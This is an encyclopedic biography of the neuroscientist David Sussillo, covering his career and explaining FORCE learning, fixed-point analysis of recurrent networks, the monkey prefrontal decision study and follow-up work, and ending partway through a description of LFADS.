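# David Sussillo: career and main work in neuroscience and machine learning

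## Career: Columbia, Stanford, Google Brain and Meta

David Sussillo (born 1975) is an American computational neuroscientist who studies the brain with mathematics and computer models. He works at Meta Reality Labs, which develops virtual-reality headsets and other wearable devices, and is an adjunct professor at Stanford University. He is known mainly for his early work with recurrent neural networks. With Larry Abbott, his doctoral supervisor at Columbia University, he devised FORCE learning, a method for training these networks, and with Omri Barak he showed how to find out how a trained network works internally. He and his colleagues then used trained networks to propose explanations of recordings from monkeys' brains.

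An artificial neural network is a computer model made of many simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, weights them by the strength of the connections, adds them up and passes on a result. Training means adjusting the connection strengths until the network gives the right outputs. The usual procedure, backpropagation, works backwards from the error at the output to find how much each connection contributed to it, then changes every connection a little to shrink the error. This is simplest in a feed-forward network, where signals travel only one way. In a recurrent neural network, the units feed back on one another, as neurons in the brain do, so the network's present state depends on its past. That makes it a dynamical system, which is anything whose state changes over time by a fixed rule, such as the weather. Some dynamical systems are chaotic, which means that tiny differences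 in the starting state grow until the outcomes are unrelated, and nobody can set a starting state precisely enough to repeat a run exactly. Population activity is the joint activity of many neurons, treated as one point moving through a space with one axis per neuron. If three neurons fire 5, 20 and 10 times a second, the point is at (5, 20, 10), and it moves as their firing rates change. The activity of a recurrent network's units traces the same kind of path, so researchers can compare a network with a brain.

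Much of the story of how Sussillo got from one post to the next comes from Sussillo himself. He told it at length in September 2023 to the journalist Brady Huggett, whose podcast episode appeared that December (Huggett (2023), in *FORCE learning and finding an out with David Sussillo*), and again in a memoir, *Emergence* (2026), which Grand Central published on 17 March. The book grew out of a talk about his life that he gave to neuroscientists at Princeton in 2022. He described the book to Huggett as the same story in more detail, "with drama and scenes", so its dialogue is best taken as recollection. Institutional biographies confirm the degrees, the employers and several of the dates, but his account is the only source for the rejections, dismissals and second chances in between.

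### The way into neuroscience

Sussillo traces his interest in computers to the arcade games of his childhood in Albuquerque. He told the radio station KUNM, in *Author David Sussillo on growing up in Albuquerque and finding his path*, that this turned into an interest in how brains compute. He went to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh to study physics, but switched to computer science after a class in experimental physics put him off. He came to regret the switch somewhat, because computational neuroscience relies on physics and he has had little use for the complexity theory and abstract algebra he learned instead. He did keep the ability to program.

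In his third year he needed money and took a job at a Pittsburgh start-up. Users would pay to send a question through a network of people, and everyone in the chain that led to an answer would get a share. He helped build the system, became a technical manager, grew tired of the people and quit. By the end of his fourth year he had also left the university, about four courses short of a degree. He then joined a start-up founded by Carnegie Mellon computer science professors who wanted a better programming language for the behaviour of game characters. That job took him to Boston. He later moved to New York and worked at a couple more start-ups until the dot-com bubble burst in 2001. Publishers Weekly's review of *Emergence* (2025) wrongly places his dot-com years after his PhD, which he finished in 2009.

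He wanted to go to graduate school, so he completed his Carnegie Mellon degree by taking the missing courses at Brooklyn College and Columbia. He still had no money. Columbia paid its administrative staff poorly but let them study for free, so from about 2001 to 2003 he looked after the electrical engineering department's UNIX computers while earning a master's in electrical engineering. The department let him try a couple of neuroscience classes. He was looking for a field where technical skill might bear on "the human condition", as he put it to Huggett, and neuroscience seemed to fit.

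At first, only Boston University offered Sussillo a PhD place, and he did not want to return to Boston. At Columbia, he saw the prospective neuroscience students come for their visiting weekend, but he was not among them. At the last minute, the department head called and asked whether he would like to join Columbia's neuroscience programme. Sussillo assumes that somebody had dropped out.

He began in an experimental laboratory, but he and the professor were "oil and water", and the professor dismissed him. He spent his third year in Austria on a Fulbright grant, probably working with Wolfgang Maass, a theorist at the Graz University of Technology. Sussillo, Toyoizumi and Maass submitted *Self-Tuning of Neural Circuits Through Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity* in December 2006 and published it in 2007. Sussillo names Maass as one of two scientists whose ideas inspired FORCE learning.

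After a happy year in Austria, Sussillo entered the fourth year of his doctorate with no laboratory or thesis topic. Columbia's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience had just formed, and the department head asked Abbott to take him. Sussillo thinks the department head felt that the first professor had treated him harshly. Abbott, a theoretical physicist who had become one of neuroscience's leading theorists, did not want a student whom another laboratory had thrown out, but he agreed to a three-month trial after the department head persisted. In a memoir excerpt that the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter published with *David Sussillo on persistence, luck and the bonds between life and work*, Sussillo calls this arguably the greatest stroke of luck he has ever had.

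Abbott and Sussillo thought alike. Abbott tried out his ideas in a simulator he had written, with sliders and moving graphs. When a simulation failed, he could rewind it, change a parameter and watch what happened. This way of working was familiar to Sussillo, who had come to computers through arcade games, and he compares it to playing for scientific breakthroughs instead of high scores. Abbott also advised him to look closely at problems that other people call unsolvable. Training recurrent networks was one of these in 2006, when, by Sussillo's account, most AI researchers had given up on neural networks of every kind.

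They took about six months to find a project that interested them both. The project became FORCE learning and his thesis, *Learning in chaotic recurrent networks* (2009). He says the resulting paper changed his career "hugely". The work also gave him a rare skill, though not many employers wanted it at the time.

### Stanford and Google Brain

Sussillo stayed at Columbia briefly as a postdoctoral researcher and began the work with Barak, who is now at the Technion in Israel. At Stanford, Krishna Shenoy and Mark Churchland were recording from the brains of monkeys as the animals moved, and it seemed that ideas from Abbott's group might help explain the data. Nearly everyone in those laboratories was an experimentalist, and they wanted to see whether a theorist would be useful, so Sussillo flew out for another trial, this time for two weeks. By the end, both sides could see that the methods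 applied, and he joined Shenoy's group in 2010. Neurotree, an online family tree of academics, gives the same date on its page *David Sussillo, PhD*.

At Stanford, a study of the prefrontal cortex with Valerio Mante, William Newsome and Shenoy made a professorship a realistic prospect for Sussillo, and he had interviews lined up at universities. He gave Huggett two reasons for turning away from them. First, he believed a post at a top university meant sixty-hour weeks until retirement, and he said he was "allergic" to the idea, especially after growing up in group homes. He acknowledged that not every academic works like that, but he thinks it is pathological that universities treat such hours as normal. Second, he had been studying artificial networks to understand brains, and he could just as well study the networks for their own sake. By his account, Google Brain, the company's new research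 group for neural networks, was hiring almost anyone who knew how to train one.

For his interview talk at Google, Sussillo gave the computer scientists a detailed lecture on neurophysiology, suited to a listener like Newsome. He believes they understood neither the content nor why he was telling them about it. A recruiter turned him down after he had already cancelled his university interviews, and the next option on his list was a social media site. Three months later the recruiter called again to say that Google might have made a mistake. This time Sussillo spoke with Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, and Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, and got the job. He never learned what had changed, but he guesses that a few senior people argued for him.

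He worked at Google Brain from 2014 to 2020. A biography from KIBM, a neuroscience institute at the University of California, San Diego, also says he started in 2014 and dates his PhD to 2009. In *David Sussillo*, his summary for a series of talks on scientists' lives, Sussillo (2022) described his work there as finding out how artificial neural networks function and applying the lessons to data from brains. He remembers the early years there as a time when "anything goes". Managers placed engineers from Google's product teams among the researchers so that advances in training networks could go straight into the company's services.

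While at Google, Sussillo was also on the adjunct faculty of Stanford's electrical engineering department, according to a Simons Foundation biography from those years, *David Sussillo, Ph.D*. Neurotree lists a postdoctoral researcher, Matthew Golub, under him at Stanford from 2017 to 2022 and a doctoral student, YoungJu Jo, from 2018. The US National Institutes of Health and the Simons Collaboration on the Global Brain, a private programme that pays for research on neural activity, have funded his academic work.

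### Meta, and the case for industry

Sussillo left Google in 2020 and had joined Meta Reality Labs by November 2022. According to his summary for the talk series that month, he managed a team of scientists developing brain-machine interfaces for future computers. He belongs to a group that Meta acquired in New York. The group's main product is a wristband that reads electrical activity in the muscles.

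By 2023 he had spent nearly a decade in corporate research. When Huggett asked whether academics look down on it, he said that they do, and that they are wrong. He spoke only of science and technology, and his argument was mostly about how companies and universities divide up the work. A company has money and can hire for many roles, including research engineers and managers who want to manage, while a university professor has to be the manager as well, whether or not the job suits them. Company scientists can also keep doing science and still win promotions and raises, but he said that a university scientist who does not want to run a laboratory will not survive.

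He also finds corporate research much more collaborative, and he blames the difference on the way universities train people. Doctoral students have to learn by spending a few years exploring before they find the direct way to solve a problem. Sussillo considers this training a proper and important task for a university, but he thinks it leaves many scientists with a myth of the lone genius, so they keep writing all their own code and soldering all their own circuits long after they have stopped being students. He considers the habit especially bad in neuroscience, perhaps because neuroscientists come from so many other fields.

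In this account, academia's one large remaining advantage is the freedom to choose questions. A professor can study anything that somebody will fund. Corporate researchers have a narrower choice because the company means to make money from the results, and Sussillo accepts this as a condition of working in industry.

The comparison may not apply widely, because it comes from one person's experience of two very rich companies, and Google Brain in 2014 was hardly a typical corporate laboratory. The freedom he enjoyed there owed a good deal to timing, since Google was betting heavily on neural networks and few people knew how to train them. He has also had students and public grants through Stanford, which let him pursue questions that would not lead to a product. Someone with only the company job would feel the narrower range of questions more than he has. The point about careers is harder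 to dismiss, because it concerns how universities promote people and does not depend on how generous a particular employer is.

His title at Meta has changed since that interview. Huggett introduced him in December 2023 as a senior research manager. The Transmitter's *David Sussillo*, a contributor biography that links to an article of March 2026, lists him as a Senior Staff Research Scientist, affiliated at Stanford with both the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute and electrical engineering. Technology companies commonly use "staff" titles for senior scientists who do not manage, so he may have taken the option he had praised. But he may still run a team, since the notes to *Meta NeuroScientist SHOCKED Me* (2026), a podcast by the physicist Brian Keating, describe him as leading research at Reality Labs in March 2026.

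Hachette Book Group's *David Sussillo*, his publisher's biography, describes him only as someone who "has been" a scientist at Google Brain and Meta, which leaves open whether he still is. The introduction to *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, an interview that The Transmitter published on 27 October 2026, puts his time at the two companies at "almost two decades". He started at Google in 2014, so he had spent about twelve years in industry by then. The magazine may have counted from 2006, when he came to Abbott's laboratory. Since there is no report of a departure, he most likely still holds both the Meta job and the Stanford post in late 2026.

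## Training recurrent networks and finding out how they work

FORCE learning turns a random recurrent network into one that does a particular job, and fixed-point analysis explains how the trained network does it.

### The random networks behind FORCE learning

Backpropagation is hard to use in a recurrent network because the error has to travel back through the network's past, one moment at a time. Each step multiplies the error by connection strengths, so over many steps it tends to either grow uncontrollably or shrink toward zero, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) explained in *Long Short-Term Memory*. Chaos makes training even harder because a tiny change to one connection can alter all the activity that follows.

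Herbert Jaeger's echo state networks and Wolfgang Maass's liquid state machines avoid the problem by keeping the recurrent connections random and fixed. An input sets off complicated activity in the network, and the output is a weighted sum of that activity. Training adjusts only the weights in this sum. Finding them is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to data, and has a known solution. In 2004 Jaeger and Harald Haas also sent the output back into the network, which lets a network produce a pattern without any input. During training they replaced this feedback with the correct output, so that errors could not feed back into the network.

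Meanwhile, Abbott was studying the physics of random networks with Haim Sompolinsky and Kanaka Rajan. In these networks, a number called g scales the strength of all the recurrent connections. In a large network without input, activity dies away if g is below 1 and is chaotic if g is above 1. Jaeger and Haas had started with quiet networks, but models of spontaneously active brain circuits are typically chaotic. However, a strong enough input can make a chaotic network's activity regular. Sussillo told Huggett that he was the person who combined this physics with the echo state method of training.

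### How FORCE learning works

Sussillo and Abbott (2009), in *Generating Coherent Patterns of Activity from Chaotic Neural Networks*, typically used 1,000 units. Each has an activation x and a firing rate r = tanh(x), where tanh is a function that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. For all the units together, the network equation is:

τ dx/dt = −x + gJr + uz, with z = wᵀr

The time constant τ, 10 milliseconds, sets how quickly the units' activations change. The term −x makes each unit's activation decay, and gJr is the input the units receive from one another through the random connections J. The output z is the sum of the firing rates, each multiplied by its output weight in w. The last term, uz, feeds the output back to every unit through random weights u. In the basic version, training changes only w.

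The aim is to make z follow a target f(t), such as a triangle wave. At short intervals Δt, the procedure measures the error and corrects the weights:

e(t) = w(t−Δt)ᵀr(t) − f(t)

w(t) = w(t−Δt) − e(t)P(t)r(t)

P is a matrix of learning rates. It starts as the identity matrix divided by a constant α, and it changes at every step as well:

P(t) = P(t−Δt) − [P(t−Δt)r(t)r(t)ᵀP(t−Δt)] / [1 + r(t)ᵀP(t−Δt)r(t)]

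This is recursive least squares, a standard method in engineering. It lowers the learning rate for activity patterns that have already occurred often and strongly, so training soon stops changing the weights for those patterns but keeps adjusting the others.

If all the output weights start at zero, the output is also zero and the error is −f. The formulas then give an error of −αf/(α + rᵀr) immediately after the first update. The quantity rᵀr, the sum of the squared firing rates, is roughly as large as the number of units. If it is 500 and α is 1, a single update cuts the error to 1/501 of the target, or about 0.2 per cent. Conventional training starts with large errors and slowly reduces them, whereas FORCE ("first-order reduced and controlled error") learning makes the output nearly right at once. The weights at first suit only that moment, so the rest of training is a search for weights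 that no longer need to change.

Keeping the error small also suppresses the chaos. Because z is close to f from the first update, the feedback sends every unit a signal close to the target. If that signal is strong enough, the chaos stops and the network's activity synchronizes with the target. When the target repeats, the network then passes through much the same states in every cycle, so one fixed set of weights can work for all the cycles. The corrections shrink, and eventually the researcher can switch off training and the network will keep producing the pattern by itself. The network learned a triangle wave in only four cycles.

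The small error left in the feedback is useful. If the network receives only the perfect target during training, as in Jaeger and Haas's method, training never corrects the small deviations that will occur later, and these can grow. Sussillo and Abbott tested this by mixing the target with the network's own output in the feedback. Most runs were stable only when the target made up less than 15 per cent of the mixture. Adding noise to perfect feedback helped, but only about half the runs succeeded, and their errors were larger than with FORCE learning.

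Starting with a chaotic network also helped. As Sussillo and Abbott raised g, training took fewer cycles and left smaller errors, but at about 1.56 the feedback could no longer suppress the chaos and learning failed. In his memoir, Sussillo compares the chaotic network to a wild horse that follows a steady lead mare while its trainers gently guide it. The lead mare is a fair comparison for the feedback, but "gently" is misleading because the method depends on strong, rapid weight changes at the start.

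The 2009 networks learned to produce square waves, sums of 16 sine waves, and single sine waves with periods from 60 milliseconds to 8 seconds. One network imitated the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system from weather modelling. Its output matched the target for a while and then drifted away, as any imitation of a chaotic system must, but it still looked like a solution of the equations. Another network held four independent bits in memory, which requires 16 stable states. In the most elaborate example, a single network trained on recordings of people walking and running generated 95 changing joint angles, and a constant input selected the gait. The memory and walking networks used versions of the method that also trained connections inside the network or in a second network supplying the feedback. The basic version failed on a sine wave of very low amplitude because the feedback was too weak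 to suppress the network's chaotic activity.

Sussillo and Abbott offered the method as a model of how brains learn or, more cautiously, as a way to build model circuits for study. The case that brains learn this way is weak, because connections would have to change very fast under the control of an error signal. They acknowledged that this does not match typical experiments on lasting changes in synapses. Building model circuits does not require that assumption, and Sussillo later used the method for this purpose.

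### Could nobody train recurrent networks before?

Sussillo told Huggett that before about 2012 the general view was that backpropagation could not train recurrent networks and that, "looking past Schmidhuber", nobody was trying. In the published excerpt from his memoir, he writes, without making that exception, that decades of effort had produced no effective way to train them.

In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network with memory units. Inside each unit, the error signal used in training can travel back through time without growing or shrinking, and adjustable gates control what enters and leaves. Training could then connect events more than 1,000 steps apart. In their comparisons with five earlier kinds of recurrent network or training method, LSTM learned much faster and succeeded more often.

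Some older methods also worked, but less reliably than LSTM. A course page at Willamette University, also called *Long Short-Term Memory*, gives the example of the embedded Reber grammar, a set of rules for strings of symbols in which an early symbol determines one near the end. Real-time recurrent learning, an older gradient method, sometimes learned the grammar after about 100,000 training strings, while LSTM always learned it, usually after about 10,000.

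The broad claim is therefore wrong, but Sussillo and Abbott's own claim in 2009 was narrower. They cited methods for training recurrent networks going back to 1986, called them demanding and difficult to use, and wrote that these methods generally fail to converge when the network is chaotic. Training a network that starts out chaotic, with its feedback left connected, was an advance, and it mattered to neuroscientists because such networks resemble their models of brain circuits.

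Al Mubasher and Awad's survey of machine learning, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), found that the largest systems still depend on backpropagation and its close relatives. Sussillo accepts that backpropagation is now the normal choice, but told Huggett that FORCE learning is still used in areas such as physics and soft robotics where backpropagation is not possible.

### Limits and successors

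FORCE learning falls behind partly because it trains only the output weights. In the network equation, sending the output back through u has the same effect as adding uᵢwⱼ to the connection from unit j to unit i. A network of 1,000 units has a million possible connections, but training can choose only the 1,000 output weights, which must also produce the right output. DePasquale, Cueva and colleagues, including Abbott, identified this restriction in *full-FORCE* (2018) and cited work on tasks such as speech recognition in which FORCE networks needed many more units than gradient-trained ones.

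Their method, full-FORCE, can change every recurrent connection. It uses a second random network that receives the target as an input. This input suppresses the second network's chaos and mixes the target into its activity. Recursive least squares then adjusts the first network until the input each unit receives from its neighbours matches the combined input its counterpart in the second network receives from its neighbours and the target. After training, the first network generates the target signal internally, and the researcher can discard the second.

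Full-FORCE reliably trained networks of 200 units to produce an oscillation that repeatedly speeds up and slows down, while FORCE needed 400 units. Networks that were too small still failed with longer training. The full-FORCE networks were also more robust to noise.

DePasquale and colleagues improved the results further by giving the second network a "hint". In one task, two pulses arrived and the network had to respond after a delay equal to the gap between them. A 1,000-unit network got 4 per cent of trials right without a hint and 91 per cent with a hint signal that rose during the gap and fell during the delay, like a timer. However, researchers must know roughly how to solve the task to design a good hint, so a network trained this way is weaker evidence of the solutions training would produce without hints. The experiments compared full-FORCE with ordinary FORCE, so they don't show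 that it matches gradient training.

FORCE learning can also train spiking networks, whose model neurons send brief pulses as real neurons do. Backpropagation requires a smooth approximation of these pulses because the sudden jump when a neuron fires has no usable slope, but FORCE learning needs only the network's activity and output error. Nicola and Clopath (2017), in *Supervised learning in spiking neural networks with FORCE training*, applied it to three common models of a spiking neuron. After 900 seconds of simulated training, a network of 5,000 neurons played a passage from Beethoven's "Ode to Joy" correctly for 82 per cent of a 1,000-second test. Other networks reproduced a zebra finch's song and replayed a scene from a film.

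Newton and Nicola (2025) examined how much the timing of individual spikes matters in such networks in *Comparison of FORCE trained spiking and rate neural networks*. They trained pairs of networks that were identical except that one used spikes and the other used smoothly varying firing rates. When learning was slow, the two could largely swap their trained weights and still do the task. When it was fast, the spiking network's weights still worked in the rate network, but the rate network's weights failed in the spiking one. Faster learning made the rate networks more accurate but mostly made the spiking ones less stable. Newton and Nicola concluded that FORCE learning finds a solution based on average firing rates. A spiking network trained this way is therefore a poor guide to circuits that depend on exact spike times.

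### Finding fixed points

In the basic FORCE network, the recurrent connections are as random after training as before, so they don't show how the trained network works. In *Opening the Black Box* (2012, printed in Neural Computation in 2013), Sussillo and Barak instead studied how the network's state changes over time. Sussillo credits Barak with the technical work that made searching for fixed points practical. He thinks they were the first to reverse-engineer a trained network "of any sophistication", though he describes the mathematics as textbook material that they brought into a new field.

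If x is the state of the whole network, the rule dx/dt = F(x) gives the direction and speed of its motion from any point. At a fixed point, F(x) = 0. Sussillo and Barak searched for such points by minimising half the squared speed:

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

This quantity is never negative, and it is zero only at a fixed point. They started from states the network had passed through while doing its task, and searched by computer near each one for states with a lower q. Minimising q can find both stable fixed points and saddles, which attract the state from some directions and repel it in others. Simply running the network finds the stable fixed points, because the state settles into them, but not the saddles.

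The next step is to linearise the equations near a fixed point x*. A small displacement δ from x* changes approximately as dδ/dt = F′(x*)δ, where F′(x*) is a matrix of slopes called the Jacobian. This equation separates into patterns of activity, each with a number called an eigenvalue that determines whether it grows or dies away. The fixed point is stable if all the patterns die away, and a saddle if some grow and others die away.

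A single unit that excites itself is enough to show how this works:

dx/dt = −x + tanh(2x)

The right-hand side is zero at x = 0 and near x = ±0.96. Its slope is −1 + 2(1 − tanh²(2x)), which is +1 at x = 0, so a small displacement there grows. Near ±0.96 the slope is about −0.83, so a small displacement shrinks. If the unit starts at 0.1, it climbs to about 0.96, and if it starts at −0.1, it falls to about −0.96. The unit stays at either value until an input pushes it across zero, so it stores one bit. If the 2 in the equation were 0.5, the only fixed point would be a stable one at zero, and the unit would store nothing.

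Sussillo and Barak found the same principle in a network of 1,000 units that they had trained, using FORCE learning, to store three bits. Each bit had its own input and output. A pulse of +1 or −1 on an input set the matching output to that value, and the output had to hold it until a new pulse changed it. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each possible combination of the three bits. Another 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, lying between the stable points. The last two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use.

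To check whether the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak gradually strengthened the input pulse for one switch between memories. With each increase, the state came closer to the saddle before falling back, until a pulse was strong enough to carry it over to the new memory. The saddle thus marks the boundary between two memories, as zero does for the single unit. Nobody had designed this arrangement. Some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them.

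A line attractor can store a quantity that varies smoothly, whereas separate stable points can store only discrete values, such as a bit. The network's state returns to the line if it is pushed off, but it can rest anywhere along it. Inputs that push the state one way or the other along the line therefore leave it at a position that records their running total. In the linear description, one eigenvalue is close to zero and the others make displacements off the line die away. Line attractors became central to Sussillo's later explanations of brain recordings and of networks trained on language.

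A trained network does not have to form a perfect line, because it only has to hold the value for as long as the task lasts. Sussillo and Barak therefore also looked for slow points, where q is small but not zero. They trained a 100-unit network to report the average of the last two input pulses, which requires storing two numbers and so calls for a plane instead of a line. The network had only two true fixed points, but it also had a sheet of slow points, along which the state drifted too slowly to matter much during a trial of about 30 seconds.

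### When the analysis can mislead

A network's fixed points depend on its input, as Sussillo and Barak showed with a 200-unit network that produced sine waves at 51 frequencies, each selected by a different constant input. Each input had its own fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, which did not exist without that input. Linearisation around this point accurately predicted the oscillation's frequency, even though the network's state was circling far from it. The analysis is less reliable when the input keeps changing, because the fixed points then move or disappear while the network runs. Fixed points found with the input off may also not describe what the network does when it is on. Sussillo and Barak left the analysis of changing inputs to later work.

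Linearisation can also fail to show whether a fixed point is stable. In both dx/dt = −x + tanh(x) and dx/dt = x³, the right-hand side has zero slope at x = 0. In the first equation the state returns to zero, because the right-hand side is roughly −x³/3 nearby. In the second it runs away. The Hartman–Grobman theorem, which guarantees that a linear approximation has the right general form near a fixed point, does not cover such cases. This matters for recurrent networks because a perfect line attractor has a zero eigenvalue along its length. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) noted in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* that this theoretical gap had not caused major trouble in practice.

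They were more concerned about states that lie between fixed points. The search produces a list of fixed points but does not show which one to use for such a state. Small errors also build up when the linear equations run for many steps, so researchers had resorted to predicting one step at a time from the network's true state. An analysis can pass that test even if it cannot reproduce the whole computation.

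Smith and colleagues addressed this by training the recurrent network together with a linear version of it and a helper network that outputs the point to linearise around. On a three-bit memory task, the linear version followed whole trials with much less error than the standard method. But this training also pushes the recurrent network towards behaviour that the linear version can copy, so the method cannot be used to explain a network already trained another way.

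## Recurrent networks as explanations of brain recordings

Experimenters can record from hundreds of a monkey's neurons but cannot see how they all connect, whereas they can inspect every connection in an artificial network. At Stanford, Sussillo and his colleagues therefore trained a recurrent network on the same task as an animal, compared its activity with the animal's population activity, and used fixed-point analysis to find out how the network solved the task. They then treated the network's solution as a hypothesis about the brain. Because they specified only the task and training produced the solution, the hypothesis could be one that nobody had thought of. The weakness is that networks with different internal workings can produce similar activity.

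### Motion or colour?

The best-known example concerns the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps animals adapt their behaviour to the situation. Single neurons there respond to confusing mixtures of signals, and Sussillo told Huggett that Newsome used to call the region "the zoo".

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, trained two macaques to watch a cloud of moving red and green dots for three-quarters of a second. A cue indicated whether to judge the dots' main direction or their main colour, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The strength of the motion and colour signals varied from trial to trial, and the same dots could require opposite answers depending on the cue. Over 140 sessions and nearly 287,000 trials, the monkeys' choices depended strongly on the relevant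 signal and only weakly on the other. Mante and Newsome designed the study, and Mante collected the data. Sussillo built the recurrent network, and he and Mante did the analysis.

The recordings came from in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps control eye movements. They covered 388 single neurons and 1,014 small groups of neurons whose signals the electrodes could not separate. Most of these units were recorded in different sessions, so the team averaged the responses to each type of trial and combined them into one population. The population's activity moved along one direction as the monkey formed a choice, and along others according to the motion, the colour and the current rule.

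Irrelevant motion shifted the population activity in the prefrontal cortex nearly as much as relevant motion did, although many neuroscientists expected the brain to filter out the irrelevant signal before it got there. Strong irrelevant motion shifted the activity more than relevant motion of medium strength, yet it hardly affected the choice. "We were quite surprised," Newsome told Neuroscience News. The colour signal in the second monkey was ambiguous because it looked much like the activity for a choice, as early filtering would predict. The evidence against early filtering therefore comes from motion in both monkeys and colour in one.

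Sussillo's network received noisy motion and colour signals, plus a context signal indicating which of the two to judge. At the end of each trial it had to output +1 or −1. He trained it with backpropagation instead of FORCE learning. The context signal could not weaken the other inputs on their way in, so the network had to select the relevant one internally.

Fixed-point analysis revealed an approximate line attractor for each rule, with a stable point at each end for the two choices. Relevant evidence moved the network's state along the line, while irrelevant evidence had no lasting effect. This difference was puzzling because a brief pulse of either type of evidence at first pushed the state along the line under both rules.

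A system with two variables shows how this can happen. Let a be the position along the line and b the distance from it:

da/dt = kb

db/dt = −b

Suppose the context sets k to 1 when motion matters and to −1 when colour matters. A pulse of motion moves the state from (0, 0) to (1, 1). As b falls back to zero, a changes by k in total, so it ends at 2 under the motion rule and at 0 under the colour rule. If a pulse of colour moves the state to (1, −1), a ends at 0 under the motion rule and at 2 under the colour rule. The pulses and the line are the same in both contexts, and only the path back to the line differs.

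In general, a pulse i moves the final position along the line by s · i, the sum of the products of the matching entries of s and i. Mante and colleagues called s, which is (1, k) here, the selection vector. In their network, the context turned this vector so that it lined up with the relevant input and was at right angles to the irrelevant one.

The network reproduced the main features of the recordings, except that its motion and colour signals lasted as long as the input did, while in the monkeys they faded before the dots disappeared. Mante and colleagues suggested that the brain weakens its sensory inputs once it has reached a decision.

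### Changed dynamics or changed inputs?

The network could also solve the task if the context changed the input i but not the selection vector. In the example, if k stays at 1 and a motion pulse under the colour rule moves the state to (1, −1) or (−1, 1) instead of (1, 1), a ends at 0 and the network ignores the motion. The table gives the position along the line just after a motion pulse and after the state has settled.

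| What the context changes | Motion rule | Colour rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent dynamics (k) | 1, then 2 | 1, then 0 |
| Input, at right angles to the line | 1, then 2 | 1, then 0 |
| Input, along the line | 1, then 2 | −1, then 0 |

Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, tested these possibilities by fitting linear models directly to the 2013 recordings. In one kind of model, only the recurrent dynamics could change with the context, and in another, only the inputs could. The two kinds fitted equally well, each explaining about 27 per cent of the variation in the unsmoothed responses. A model in which neither could change did much worse, and a far more flexible model did little better.

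The changes in the inputs were small. In the first monkey, irrelevant motion was on average 38 per cent weaker than relevant motion, and irrelevant colour 22 per cent weaker than relevant colour. The directions of the two inputs turned by about 33 and 25 degrees. In 2013 the team had judged the drop in input strength too small to explain the monkeys' behaviour, but in this model the drop and the change of direction together were enough.

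Soldado-Magraner and colleagues also found features in the recordings that the trained network lacked. Each sensory input needed more than one dimension, and the brain combined the evidence in two phases, first with rotating activity that faded quickly and then with slow activity that kept the result. *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) had also reported two phases, but with the rotation in the later one.

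Sussillo and Mante took part in the most thorough re-examination of their result. For *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (2024), Pagan, Tang and colleagues trained rats on a version of the task that used sounds. A rat heard brief high and low tones from its left and right for 1.3 seconds. Depending on the rule, it had to judge either which side had more tones or which pitch was more common. The team recorded 3,495 neurons in seven rats. Because they knew exactly when each tone played, they could follow its effect on the population activity.

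This lets them recognise a change of input along the line, because only that change makes a tone's effect differ immediately between the two rules. All the rats did the task well, but they varied widely in how quickly the difference appeared, and the same rat could differ between side and pitch. The variation also showed up in behaviour. If the difference takes time to develop, the rule should matter less for a tone just before the decision than for an earlier one. As predicted, the neural and behavioural measures were negatively correlated (−0.73). However, the method cannot show whether a slow difference comes from changed dynamics or changed inputs (the first two rows of the table).

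The same study found two reasons why the 2013 work pointed so firmly to changed dynamics. One is that Sussillo's analysis used the equation for the units' activations, where the sensory input enters in the same way under both rules. But a unit's firing rate is a curved function of its activation, so the context can move the unit to a flatter part of the curve, where the same input changes its firing less. The original analysis could not detect this. Pagan and colleagues repeated the analysis with firing rates on 1,000 newly trained networks, and most still relied mainly on changed dynamics.

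The other reason, which is more serious for the whole approach, is that training found only a small part of the range of possible solutions. Pagan and colleagues could also design networks with any mixture of the three mechanisms, and these networks did the task and produced averaged activity much like the animals'. A mechanism that appears in nearly every trained network may therefore reflect the training method more than the brain.

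Zhang, Feng and Min (2025) showed in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* that the structure of a network's connections also limits which mechanisms it can use. In their simplest networks, the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i is the product of one number for i and one for j, like the feedback term in FORCE learning. These "rank-one" networks can do the task, but only by changing their inputs. Changing the selection vector requires more complex connections, and Zhang and colleagues built a rank-three network that used only this mechanism. The averaged activity of the two kinds of network looked alike, so the researchers proposed other signs, in single neurons and populations, that could distinguish them.

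In 2023, before any of these three studies appeared in a journal, Sussillo told Huggett that whether the 2013 explanation was true was "anyone's guess." He valued it as a real hypothesis about data that had made little sense before. This modest assessment has held up better than the original paper's claim to have ruled out changes in the inputs. The finding that irrelevant information reaches the prefrontal cortex is better supported, since it also appeared in the rats, but Pagan and colleagues cite other studies that favour early filtering and regard the question as open.

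### LFADS: estimating activity on a single trial

Averaging over many trials, as in the 2013 study, hides what the brain did on any one of them. But the recording of a single trial is very noisy. A neuron that fires ten times a second produces a spike in only about one in ten 10-millisecond windows, so most windows are empty. Sussillo developed LFADS (Latent Factor Analysis via Dynamical Systems) for this problem with Rafal Jozefowicz, Abbott and Chethan Pandarinath, and they published it in 2016. LFADS trains a recurrent network to reproduce recordings from an animal, whereas the prefrontal network was trained to do the animal's task.

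The method assumes that the recorded neurons reflect a simpler dynamical system, and it estimates that system in steps. An encoder, which is itself a recurrent network, reads all the spikes from a trial and turns them into an estimate of a starting state. A second recurrent network, the generator, starts from that state and runs forward. At each moment, a small set of factors f summarises the generator's activity g, and the factors determine the firing rate r of every recorded neuron:

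f(t) = W₁g(t)

r(t) = exp(W₂f(t) + c)

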